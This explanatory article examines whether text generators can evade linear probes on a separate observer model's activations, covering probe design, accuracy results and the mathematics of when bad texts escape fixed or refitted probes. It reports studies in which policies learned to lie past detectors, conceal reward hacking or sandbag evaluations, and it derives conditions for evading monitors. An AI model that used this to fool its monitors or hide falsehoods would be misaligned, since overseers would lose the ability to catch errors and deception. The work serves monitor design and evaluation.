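# Can a text generator learn to evade a probe on another model's activations?

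## The generator, the observer and the probe

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to check what another has written. The checking model can give its verdict in words, or an engineer can measure its activations, the long vectors of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can turn these activations into a score for falsehood or harm. It is an open question how well such a monitor works when the generator, the model that writes the text, has an incentive to evade it.

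Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a biography of Marie Curie, and the chatbot writes that she was born in 1871 instead of 1867. Before the user sees the biography, a second language model reads it, and a probe on that model's activations returns a number. If the number exceeds a preset limit, the system raises an alarm and can withhold the biography or send it to a human reviewer; otherwise, the user receives it with the error.

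Long answers contain many errors of this kind. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of such answers, including biographies of famous people, and had a language model with web search label the names, dates and citations as supported or fabricated. Training can also make the errors more frequent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a generator for biographies that were detailed, correct and well written. It learned to write more detailed but less accurate biographies, because the extra detail raised the reward more than the errors lowered it.

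The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word monitorability for how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Monitoring is nonetheless already in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly monitor AI agents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits a team at Google with adding probes to production deployments of its Gemini models.

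### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes one vector per token. To build a probe, an engineer picks a layer, takes the vector at one token or the average over many, and calls the result h. A linear probe then computes

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its matching weight. For example, if h were (2, −1, 0.5), w were (1, 0.5, 2) and b were −1, the score s would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns that score into a probability of 0.82 that the text is bad. Real vectors are much longer, with between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers in the models used in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026).

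To fit the probe's weights, the engineer runs texts labelled good or bad through the language model, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the bad texts score high and the good ones low. The language model does not change. A linear probe can only detect a distinction that already lies along a single direction in the activations, but this restriction also means it takes less compute and is less prone to overfitting than a larger classifier.

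A monitor flags a text when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, so it can miss bad texts and flag good ones. The true positive rate is the share of bad texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 5% of the good texts in a validation set. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common bad texts are. Obeso and colleagues' strongest probes caught roughly 70% of fabricated entities in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. If 100 out of 1,000 names and dates are fabricated, such a probe would flag about 70 of them, miss about 30, and wrongly flag about 90 of the 900 real ones.

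Researchers can compare probes without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The value depends on the texts used to measure it. A generator that adapts to a probe produces different texts, so a probe that had a high AUROC before the adaptation may not have one afterward.

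### Whose activations the probe reads

Many probes read the activations of the same model that writes the text. Such a self-probe can use information that doesn't appear in the text. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested one on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, using situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

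An observer probe reads the activations of a model other than the one that generated the text. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) named this the observer paradigm in *A Single Direction of Truth*. In their setup, a separate language model with fixed weights reads a source passage and a continuation without generating any text, and a linear probe on its activations predicts whether the passage supports the continuation. Rathmayr and colleagues apply the same setup to answers that a generator writes from retrieved documents. Both groups used an observer because a company that buys access to a closed model cannot see its activations, and because a self-probe, which reads the generator's own activations, stops being valid when the company switches to another generator. An observer avoids both problems because all it needs from the generator is the finished text.

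That convenience also limits which kinds of evasion are possible. Because the observer's weights are fixed, its activations depend only on the text, provided the operator keeps the surrounding template and numerical precision constant. Two generators that produce the same paragraph about Curie therefore receive the same score, even if their internal computations differ. With a self-probe, however, training changes the network that the probe reads, so the score of an unchanged paragraph can fall.

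Wong and colleagues have names for the two routes. In semantic evasion the generator writes text that the probe misjudges; in representation evasion it shifts the activations behind the text. To tell them apart, they score each text on the activations of the trained generator and again on those of the generator before training:

score after training = score on the original model + representation drift

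Errors in the score on the original model reveal semantic evasion, and negative drift reveals representation evasion. For an observer probe, drift is always zero because nobody trains the observer, so only semantic evasion is possible. The generator can still change the observer's activations by writing different words, but it cannot change them while keeping the words the same.

This is why a frozen copy, the generator's own starting version with its weights fixed, counts as an observer. The two networks are identical before training, so a probe gives the same score on either. From the first update the generator changes, while the copy processes text exactly as before. Wong and colleagues point out that many experiments described as training against a probe use this arrangement. The lie detector of Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or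 Evasion*, reads the original model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also ran their probes on the frozen model, specifically to make evasion harder. A frozen copy does have the same gaps in knowledge as the generator it was copied from. If the generator wrote 1871 because it had learned the wrong year, a probe on its copy is unlikely to catch the error, and a probe on another developer's model might do better.

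### How training changes a generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more probable. The experiments of Cundy and Gleave and of Wong and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because the policy learns from its own latest answers, it can come across a kind of answer that nobody put in the training data and, if the reward is high, produce more of it.

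Preference training starts from pairs of answers in which a labeller has marked one as better. One method trains a reward model, a network that scores answers to predict the labellers' choices, and then runs reinforcement learning on that score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO usually trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, without having it generate any answers, so the policy has much less opportunity to discover new behaviour than under reinforcement learning.

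Pursued without restraint, reward can pull a policy a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for distance from the starting version, so that the policy maximises

J = R − β·KL

where R is the reward and β sets the price of moving away. KL stands for the KL divergence. To compute it, take a text that the policy writes, divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting version gave it, take the natural logarithm, and average over many such texts. The unit is the nat. Zero nats means that the distribution has not moved at all; at 5 nats, a typical text from the policy is about 150 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty makes it expensive to specialise in texts that were once very rare. It does little against a falsehood that the starting version already produced often.

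### Where the pressure to evade comes from

A prompt can instruct the generator to include a false claim and phrase it so that a monitor will not detect it. The prompt doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator has to rely on what it learned about monitors in training and any feedback in the conversation. If it never sees the probe's scores, it has to guess which phrasings will evade the probe.

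Training can also create pressure to evade a probe when nobody wants evasion. Prasad and colleagues wanted a more truthful policy, so they used probe scores to reward it for retracting or correcting fabricated claims. They chose probes because they cost about a ninetieth as much per graded answer as a large language model with web search. They report that the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evasion. Cundy and Gleave studied a detector that helps labellers spot lies. They set the reward at 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a detected lie and 2 for an undetected lie, assuming that labellers like a pleasing lie if they don't recognise it as a lie. An undetected lie therefore gets the highest reward, even though the detector is meant to promote honesty.

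Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a condition for this from a mathematical model of reinforcement learning as selection. Let a monitor catch overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K, let detected cheating forfeit a reward of 1, and let concealment cost the policy c in the same units. Concealed cheating then pays better than overt cheating whenever

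d_O − d_K > c

If a monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 50% of concealed cheating (invented values), concealed cheating brings a higher expected reward as long as the concealment itself takes away less than 0.4. The inequality compares only the two forms of cheating. Honest work may still bring a higher reward than either, and in Hochberg's model it does on tasks that the policy is confident it can solve, as long as honest effort does not lower the reward too much. The number of alarms would fall whether the policy had been corrected or had learned to conceal its cheating, so somebody has to check the texts by other means to find out which happened.

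Researchers sometimes test a probe's robustness by deliberately training a policy to evade it. They reward the policy for text that is false or harmful but scores low on the probe. This is the harshest of the tests, because the policy is trained directly for evasion and receives the probe's score thousands of times. Passing it is stronger evidence of robustness than withstanding a cleverly worded prompt, but a probe that fails may still work well against generators that weren't trained against it.

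### What "undetectable" can mean

Whether a generator can learn to write undetectable falsehoods has a different answer for each of three meanings of the word.

In the weakest sense, a text is undetectable if it scores below the threshold of one particular probe. The probe's weights w are fixed, so any rewording that moves h far enough against them gets the text past the probe. Even if the generator hasn't been trained to evade the probe, three in ten bad texts pass at a true positive rate of 70%. Training can raise that share a great deal. Some of Cundy and Gleave's settings produced policies that mostly lied and evaded the detector, while others produced honest ones.

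A much stronger claim is that no refitted probe on the same observer would work either. To test it, an engineer gathers texts from the adapted generator, labels them, and fits a new w and b. If the new probe's AUROC on fresh texts is well above 0.5, the observer's activations still separated good texts from bad, and only the old direction had failed. The claim applies to a body of texts, since one paragraph is not enough to fit a probe. A single failed refit does not establish it, because a different layer, a different type of probe or more labelled data might give a different result. To defeat every refitted probe by writing alone, a generator would have to remove every usable trace of the difference between good and bad texts from the observer's activations. The exception is when the observer lacks the relevant fact, such as when Curie was born. There may then be no trace to remove, and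 refitting will not help, though using an observer that has the fact might.

In the strongest sense, "undetectable" means that no reader could tell the bad texts from the good ones, whether that reader is another model, a human expert or a monitor that does not exist yet. How hard this is to achieve depends on what the reader may consult. Anyone with an encyclopaedia can catch the wrong year for Curie, however smoothly the generator writes. An invented remark from an unrecorded private conversation may be impossible for any reader to detect, and writing one takes no skill. If texts are undetectable in this sense, no probe on any observer can flag the bad ones more often than the good ones. But a text that scores below one probe's threshold is not necessarily undetectable, because a refitted probe or the next person to read it may easily catch it.

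## How a probe on a separate model reads text, and what it cannot know

How easily a generator can evade an observer probe depends partly on how well the probe works on text not written to evade it. The Grounding Probe, which Rathmayr and colleagues published in October 2026, is a good first example because they tested its parts separately. It estimates the probability that some part of an answer written from retrieved documents is unsupported by them.

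### From three texts to one probability

The operator joins the retrieved passages, the question and the generator's response into one text, which the observer processes in a single pass. The operator then averages the response tokens' vectors from a layer near the middle of the observer's network to get h.

The average leaves out the vectors for the passages and the question. The observer processes text from left to right, so those vectors are the same whatever response follows and cannot help separate a faithful response from an unfaithful one. The response's vectors depend on both the passages and the response's own words, so they can reflect a mismatch between the two.

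Three operations then turn h into a probability:

z = (h − μ) / σ

x = Wz

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·x + c))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in h across the training responses, so all the numbers in z are on the same scale. The matrix W, found by principal component analysis, keeps the 512 directions along which the training responses vary most. Logistic regression then fits 512 weights v and a constant c. Everything before the logistic function is linear, so the steps combine into a single score, w·h + b, and the finished probe is one direction in the observer's activations. Computing the score takes less than half a millisecond, while the observer's pass over the text takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, depending on the observer's size.

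The projection to 512 components reduces overfitting. Without it, and with default settings, the probe on the largest observer fit its training responses almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9995), but across the four observers such probes scored only 0.786–0.851 on new responses. With the projection, the gap between training and test shrank to about 0.01. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better, so either method is enough, but at least one is needed.

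Reading the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.054–0.078, and reading a single token instead of the average lowered it by at least 0.07. But because the probe is linear, the score of the average is the average of the tokens' scores, so one wrong date in a long answer may barely change it. Obeso and colleagues avoid this by scoring every token and taking the highest score within each name or date.

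### Accuracy on six generators

Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their probes on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage. They counted a response as bad if it contained at least one such passage. The test set had 2,700 further responses, 450 from each of six generators, and 34.9% of them were bad. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 for the smallest to 0.894 for the largest. Averaging the largest observer's score with that of a separate text classifier raised the AUROC to 0.924.

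These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because they pool generators with very different error rates. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. A probe that gave every Mistral response a higher score than every GPT-4 response would raise its AUROC on the pooled set without separating supported from unsupported responses within either group. The largest observer's AUROC averaged 0.857 when each generator was measured separately, with 0.811 on GPT-4 and 0.916 on Llama-2-13B.

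A company will often want to monitor a generator that did not exist when it fitted the probe. To simulate this, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted the probe without one generator's responses and then tested it on that generator. In the strictest version, which also kept the test questions out of the training data, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average. Given the variation between generators, they estimated that the loss could be about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, and none had adapted to a probe.

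The probe is much weaker at its default threshold on generators that rarely err. Rathmayr and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which is high only if the probe catches most bad responses and most of its flags are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of bad responses flagged, FP the number of good ones flagged, and FN the number of bad ones missed. The largest observer's F1 was 0.763 on the whole test set but only about 0.40 on GPT-4's responses and on GPT-3.5-turbo's. Of GPT-4's 450 responses, 42 were bad. To illustrate with invented counts, a probe that flagged 30 of these and 77 of the 408 good ones would have an F1 of 0.40, and fewer than three in ten of its flags would be correct. An operator needs labelled responses from a generator to choose a threshold that suits it.

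The probe's performance also depends on the numerical precision at which the operator runs the observer. Rathmayr and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for both fitting and testing. When the precision accidentally differed between the two during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 on the same texts. An operator who compresses the observer to save memory should therefore test the probe again, and probably refit it. Performance also varies with the type of text. On HaluEval, another benchmark, the same probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

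### Reading the activations or asking the observer

An operator could also ask the observer directly. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observers whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher on every observer, and both methods take a single pass.

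They tried only one wording, however, and did not tune it. An AUROC of 0.418 is worse than chance, which suggests that the question did not suit that observer, so a better prompt might close much of the gap. In other settings the advantage of a probe is small. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not. The model answered "yes" every time, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But most of that information was already in the model's own scores for "yes" and "no", since the difference between them ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model failed only because its threshold for saying "no" was in the wrong place. With 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage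 over these scores fell to 0.008.

A misplaced threshold cannot by itself explain the gap Rathmayr and colleagues found, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Their task was also different, and checking a long answer against several passages may be harder to sum up in one word than checking a logical step. But the result does not establish that probes are generally more accurate than asking a model directly. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared the two methods on false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive events. They showed a model its own response as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes took less compute, but were less accurate on the larger of the two models tested and about as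 accurate on the smaller.

### Earlier observers, and what they respond to

In July 2025, O'Neill and colleagues published a probe on a model other than the generator, though Rathmayr and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier probe of this kind. O'Neill's probe reads the activations at the full stop that ends the final sentence, instead of averaging over the response. With Google's Gemma-2 models as observers, it reached an F1 of 0.99 on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles.

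Those scores are far above the Grounding Probe's, but the errors were probably easier to detect. O'Neill and colleagues instructed another model to write each false sentence by inserting a made-up detail, and they acknowledge that such sentences may have recognisable patterns. RAGTruth, by contrast, contains errors that generators made while trying to answer correctly. On ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, the F1 was 0.75 for an observer with 9 billion parameters and 0.84 for one with 27 billion. In one story, a man who has been bald for years sets off for a haircut. The probe can detect this contradiction only if the observer's activations reflect what baldness implies, because matching words would not reveal it. After the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter observer further on 1,000 correct stories, with no new examples of errors,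 and refitted the probe, its F1 rose to 0.89.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran the probe over a million passages of ordinary text. The passages with the lowest scores, which are meant to indicate the best-supported text, consistently contained repetition. Pushing a generator's activations along the probe's direction made it fabricate more and repeat itself less, while pushing them in the opposite direction made it mostly repeat itself. A low score can therefore partly reflect repetition of earlier text rather than support from it.

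The observer does not have to be large if it has a source to compare the text against. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters read other models' answers together with the source documents. They combined eighteen kinds of measurement instead of using a single linear probe, and about half of the detector's power came from how strongly the reading model attended to the source. All seven models had AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth. The Grounding Probe's results rose by only 0.015 from the smallest observer to the largest. ContraTales is the exception, probably because it requires inference as well as comparison.

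However, support is a narrower property than truth. If a retrieved page wrongly gives 1871 as Marie Curie's birth year, an answer that repeats the error is supported and should pass. If the answer adds a correct detail that the page omits, the probe should flag it. O'Neill and colleagues did not test their probe on claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

### Judging a claim without a source

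When nobody supplies a source, the reading model can use only what it learned in training. Obeso and colleagues tested this case with five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a detector for each model on that model's own long answers, then ran it on the answers of the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02–0.04 of its value on the model's own answers, so most of what the detectors used was available to an outside reader. Training the detectors also adjusted the reading model through a small set of added weights. Plain linear probes, which lack this adjustment, scored about 0.04 lower on a model's own answers.

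Detectors built on larger models did better, and all the detectors did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large generator states correct facts that a smaller observer has never learned. The detector then can't easily distinguish these facts from fabrications.

The observer may also be responding to the way fabricated answers tend to sound, so high scores of this kind do not prove that it is checking facts. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a generator's activations add to a classifier that already has the prompt, the text of the answer, the generator's confidence and its consistency over repeated attempts. The activations raised AUROC by about 0.004 when the generator had to recall identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. In the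 recall task, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Villuri and colleagues similarly found that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on activations when a model wrote its answers freely.

Both results concern self-probes, and an observer cannot see part of what Li and colleagues put into their classifier. Even so, the results suggest that probes may draw on features that tend to accompany errors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related concern that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This matters for a monitor because a generator can change how a claim sounds without changing how true it is.

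### A wrong date for an unknown librarian

Suppose Marta Lindgren ran a small Swedish town's library until she retired in 1974, and only the town's archive records the date. A generator writes that she retired in 1978. The sentence is fluent and the date is plausible.

If the observer receives the archive's page along with the sentence, its activations can reflect the mismatch between 1974 and 1978, and a Grounding Probe has a fair chance of detecting it. Without the page, the observer has no information about which year is correct. Its activations will still differ a little between the two sentences because the tokens differ, but that difference is unrelated to which sentence is true.

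Suppose 100 of 1,000 such sentences about 1,000 such people are false, and all are in the same style. A threshold that flags a tenth of the sentences will catch about 10 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 90 of the true ones. Flagging everything catches all 100 false sentences but also wrongly flags all 900 true ones. The AUROC is 0.5, and refitting the probe cannot raise it.

The same probe might still score well in a test that mixes famous and obscure people. Language models make most of their factual errors on topics rare in their training data, so a probe that responds only to obscurity will, on average, give false claims higher scores than true ones. Its AUROC could be well above 0.5 on the mixed set and no better than chance on the obscure people alone. Anyone who tests an observer probe should therefore report results separately for claims the observer is unlikely to know.

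There are many such claims. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. The researchers asked each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and called a fact unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of its answers were correct. Depending on the model and the language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Within one model family, at least 80% were still unknown when the size increased from 12 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers chose a subject they expected models to know little about, so the shares would be lower for better-documented topics. An observer also only has to recognise a wrong answer, which can be easier than recalling the right one.

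Switching to another developer's model gives limited help because models from different families tend to lack the same facts. Facts that both models lacked made up 75–91% of the facts that at least one lacked. The corresponding overlap for facts they had learned was only 16–61%. A second observer can therefore catch some errors that the first misses, perhaps including one in Curie's birth year, but it will probably lack the same fact about someone like Lindgren. Retrieving a document would help more than adding a model.

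An operator can at least detect what the observer doesn't know. Aijaz and colleagues fitted linear probes on three of the models to separate questions whose answers the model knew from those it never got right. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89–0.95 before the model had generated any text. An operator could use such a probe to send unfamiliar claims to a web search or a human checker.

Ordinary truth probes do not make that separation reliably. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented cities, medicines and words. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with a statistical procedure that let them abstain. Probes trained with a third class, "neither", did better. Recognising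 a name is not enough either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found that recognition of a person or thing appeared well before reliable facts about it. An observer trained on a list of librarians that included Lindgren might therefore recognise her name without having learned when she retired.

An observer can also have learned something false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested truth probes on models further trained on invented facts. The probes tended to score those facts as true, most clearly in multiple-choice questions. If an error is common in an observer's training data, a probe on that observer may score the error as true and the correction as false.

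### A false statement and a dishonest one

Even a probe that detected every false statement would not show whether the writer believed it. The generator may have given a wrong date because it guessed, or because it was instructed to. The words are the same in both cases, so an observer probe gives them the same score.

Casademunt and colleagues built training data for their own probes in which the same text can follow different instructions. In one pair of examples, the model gives the same true answer, that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. A probe on the writing model, or on an observer that also receives the instructions, can learn to tell the two apart, but a probe on an observer that receives only the answer cannot. This is one reason to consider probes that detect the writing model's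 own intent.

What the operator should do after an alarm depends on whether the false statement was deliberate. An honest mistake calls for a correction or better sources, while a deliberate falsehood is a reason to check what else the generator has misstated. A generator can also mislead without writing anything false. The censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied sometimes left out the central facts about an event, and a probe for false statements has nothing to flag if every sentence in the answer is true.

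### Why harm can be harder to hide than falsehood

Harmful content cannot be disguised as completely as a falsehood and still serve its purpose. A false date can look exactly like a true one and still deceive the reader. But someone who asks for help with an attack on a computer network wants instructions that work, and could not use an answer that no reader could recognise as instructions for the attack.

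Harmful instructions therefore have to keep some of the features that a monitor can detect. The text has to contain whatever the reader needs in order to act, or let the reader work it out. An observer with the same knowledge and context could in principle work it out too. To hide a usable answer, the generator needs the reader to have something the observer lacks, such as expertise or earlier messages. It doesn't need this in Lindgren's case, because neither the reader nor the observer knows when she retired.

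This argument applies only to the extent that the probe responds to the content the reader needs. If most of the harmful examples in its training data were blunt and most of the harmless ones polite, the probe may have learned to detect tone, which the reader doesn't need. The studies of observer probes described above tested detection of unsupported or false statements, so their AUROCs do not show how well the same design would detect harm.

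The constraint is weakest when harm is spread over several innocuous pieces. Each answer may be ordinary technical textbook information that is dangerous only in combination with the others. A probe that scores one answer at a time then has no harmful text to detect, however well the observer represents each piece. Scoring the whole conversation would help, but the observer must be able to process that much text (the Grounding Probe cuts off its input at 4,096 tokens), and averaging over a long exchange can dilute the signal. If the pieces go to different accounts or companies, no single operator sees them together.

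Some single answers pose the same problem. An explanation of how a common type of malware spreads may be equally useful to a security team and to an attacker. Whether it does harm depends on who reads it and why, and an observer that receives only the answer has no access to either.

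## When text can escape a probe: the mathematics

Even if an observer's activations separate good texts from bad ones well, some bad texts may still pass the probe. A generator can exploit these texts much more easily if the probe's weights never change than if it must evade every probe the engineer might fit next.

### One probe, one inequality

A bad text passes a fixed linear probe when

w·h + b ≤ t

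where h is the observer's activation vector for the text and t is the threshold. This is one condition on thousands of numbers. If h has 3,072 of them, a text's activations can move in 3,071 independent directions without changing the score at all. The shortest shift that brings a flagged text down to the threshold has length (s − t)/‖w‖, where s is the text's score and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the three-number example used earlier to introduce the linear probe, s was 1.5 and w has length 2.29, so with a threshold of 0 a shift of 0.65 would be enough.

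The generator can change h only through its wording, and many vectors do not correspond to any text, let alone one that is still false or harmful. But a generator rarely needs a new kind of text to satisfy the inequality, because the probe already misses some bad texts and training only has to make similar ones more common.

### Every linear probe on one observer

If the engineer refits the probe on the generator's new texts, w and b change, and texts that passed the old probe may fail the new one. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give the condition under which no choice of w and b works. They were studying how to edit a model's activations so that no linear classifier could detect a concept such as gender, but their theorem applies to any two groups of vectors. No linear probe does better than a constant guess exactly when

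mean of h over good texts = mean of h over bad texts

"Better" here means a lower average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The theorem covers convex losses, for which the average penalty over several scores is never lower than the penalty at the average score. The logistic loss, a common choice for fitting probes, is convex.

The proof first supposes that the means are equal. Any linear score then has the same average, m, on good texts as on bad ones. Because the loss is convex, giving every text the score m cannot raise the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, the engineer can start from the best constant guess and set the weights to a small multiple of the gap between the means. This raises the scores of bad texts relative to good ones on average, and with the logistic loss, a small enough multiple always lowers the loss.

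A generator therefore has to match thousands of averages instead of satisfying one inequality. By varying how often it writes each available bad text, it can make their mean activation any weighted average of the individual vectors. If the good texts' mean is one of these weighted averages, some mixture of bad texts defeats every linear probe. By Carathéodory's theorem, the mixture needs at most one more distinct text than h has numbers. If the good texts' mean is not one of these weighted averages, there is a direction along which every bad text, and therefore every mixture of them, scores higher than the average good text.

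Even when the means match, a linear probe may still work. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking and not a convex loss. Suppose that along some direction every good text scores 0, nine in ten bad texts score 1, and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of the bad texts with no false alarms. A logistic probe would miss this direction. Its best fit gives every text the same score, so its AUROC on the texts used to fit it is exactly 0.5. An engineer whose refitted logistic probe fails should therefore try other fitting methods before concluding that linear probes cannot work.

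Pooling different topics can also hide a difference. He and colleagues edited the activations of image models so that the averages matched across a whole dataset. Among chest X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect which patients had a chest tube. The same could happen with texts on two topics. Suppose good texts score 0 on the first topic and 2 on the second, and bad texts score one unit higher on each. If 75% of the good texts and 25% of the bad ones are on the second topic, both groups average 1.5. A single probe along this direction then finds no difference in the averages, although a separate probe for each topic finds a difference of one unit.

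### A worked example in two dimensions

Let h have only two numbers, each varying around its group's centre in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1. The good texts are centred at (0, 0) and the bad ones at (2, 1). With groups of this shape,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two centres along the probe's direction and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A probe that uses only the first number has d = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

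Now the generator adapts, and its bad texts move to (0, 1). The original probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. But the second number still differs between the groups, so a refitted probe that uses it reaches an AUROC of 0.76. The table also shows two other places where the bad texts might end up.

| Centre of the bad texts | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a refitted probe | Bad texts the refitted probe flags at a 5% false positive rate |
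|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), before adapting | 0.92 | 0.94 | 72% |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 26% |
| (−2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.94 | 72% |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |

With an AUROC of 0.76, the refitted probe does better than chance but would make a weak alarm. At a false positive rate of 5%, it misses about three quarters of the bad texts.

The third row shows what can happen if the reward keeps rising as the probe's score falls. Training may then continue past the point where bad texts score like good ones, until they score far lower. The bad texts become as easy to detect as they were at the start, but only if an engineer refits the probe.

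A better original probe does not prevent this evasion. Suppose the engineer had used both numbers from the start, with the score 2h₁ + h₂. Bad texts centred at (1, −2) would average 0 on that score, the same as the good texts, and the probe would do no better than chance. But the bad texts would be as far from the good ones as before, so a refitted probe would again reach 0.94.

Refitting fails only at (0, 0), and the generator may be unable to reach that point. If the second number reflects something the text needs to be harmful, such as a working instruction, removing it would make the bad texts harmless.

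The example is simpler than real activations because both groups have the same spread, so equal means make them identical. If the bad texts were also centred at (0, 0) but had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, every linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, but a probe that measured distance from the centre would have an AUROC of 0.80. Evading linear probes can also make texts easier for other probes to detect. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, warns that an edit that depends on each text's label removes the information a linear classifier could use but can increase what a nonlinear one can extract. A generator that rewords only its bad texts makes this kind of edit.

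### Lessons from generative adversarial networks

Research on image generation has studied what happens when the classifier keeps learning too. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator of images together with a discriminator, a second network that estimates whether an image is real or generated. In monitoring, the good texts take the place of the real images, the bad texts that of the generated ones, and the constantly refitted probe that of the discriminator. The best possible discriminator gives a text x the value

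D(x) = P_good(x) / (P_good(x) + P_bad(x))

where P_good(x) and P_bad(x) are the probabilities of x among good and bad texts. A text three times as likely among the good ones gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when this value is ½ everywhere, and that this happens only if the two distributions are identical.

Text meets this condition only if the bad texts are the same texts as the good ones, in the same proportions. A sentence that gives a wrong birth year never appears among true sentences, so a generator can only evade discriminators that lack some of the information needed to tell the two apart, or cannot use it.

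An observer probe is limited in both ways. The observer may lack the information, as with the unknown librarian's retirement date, and a linear probe cannot use everything the activations contain. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies discriminators that are linear in a fixed set of features, and proves that the generator's best outputs are exactly those whose average features match the real data's. When the features are the observer's activations, this is the equal-means condition again.

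Larger classifiers lie between these two cases. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that a generator can defeat a discriminator of limited size while its output remains very different from the real data. The number of distinct outputs the generator needs grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports a crude first test in which the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. By analogy, to evade a larger probe, a generator should need to find a wider variety of bad texts that resemble good ones. These results do not show how easily training finds outputs that work.

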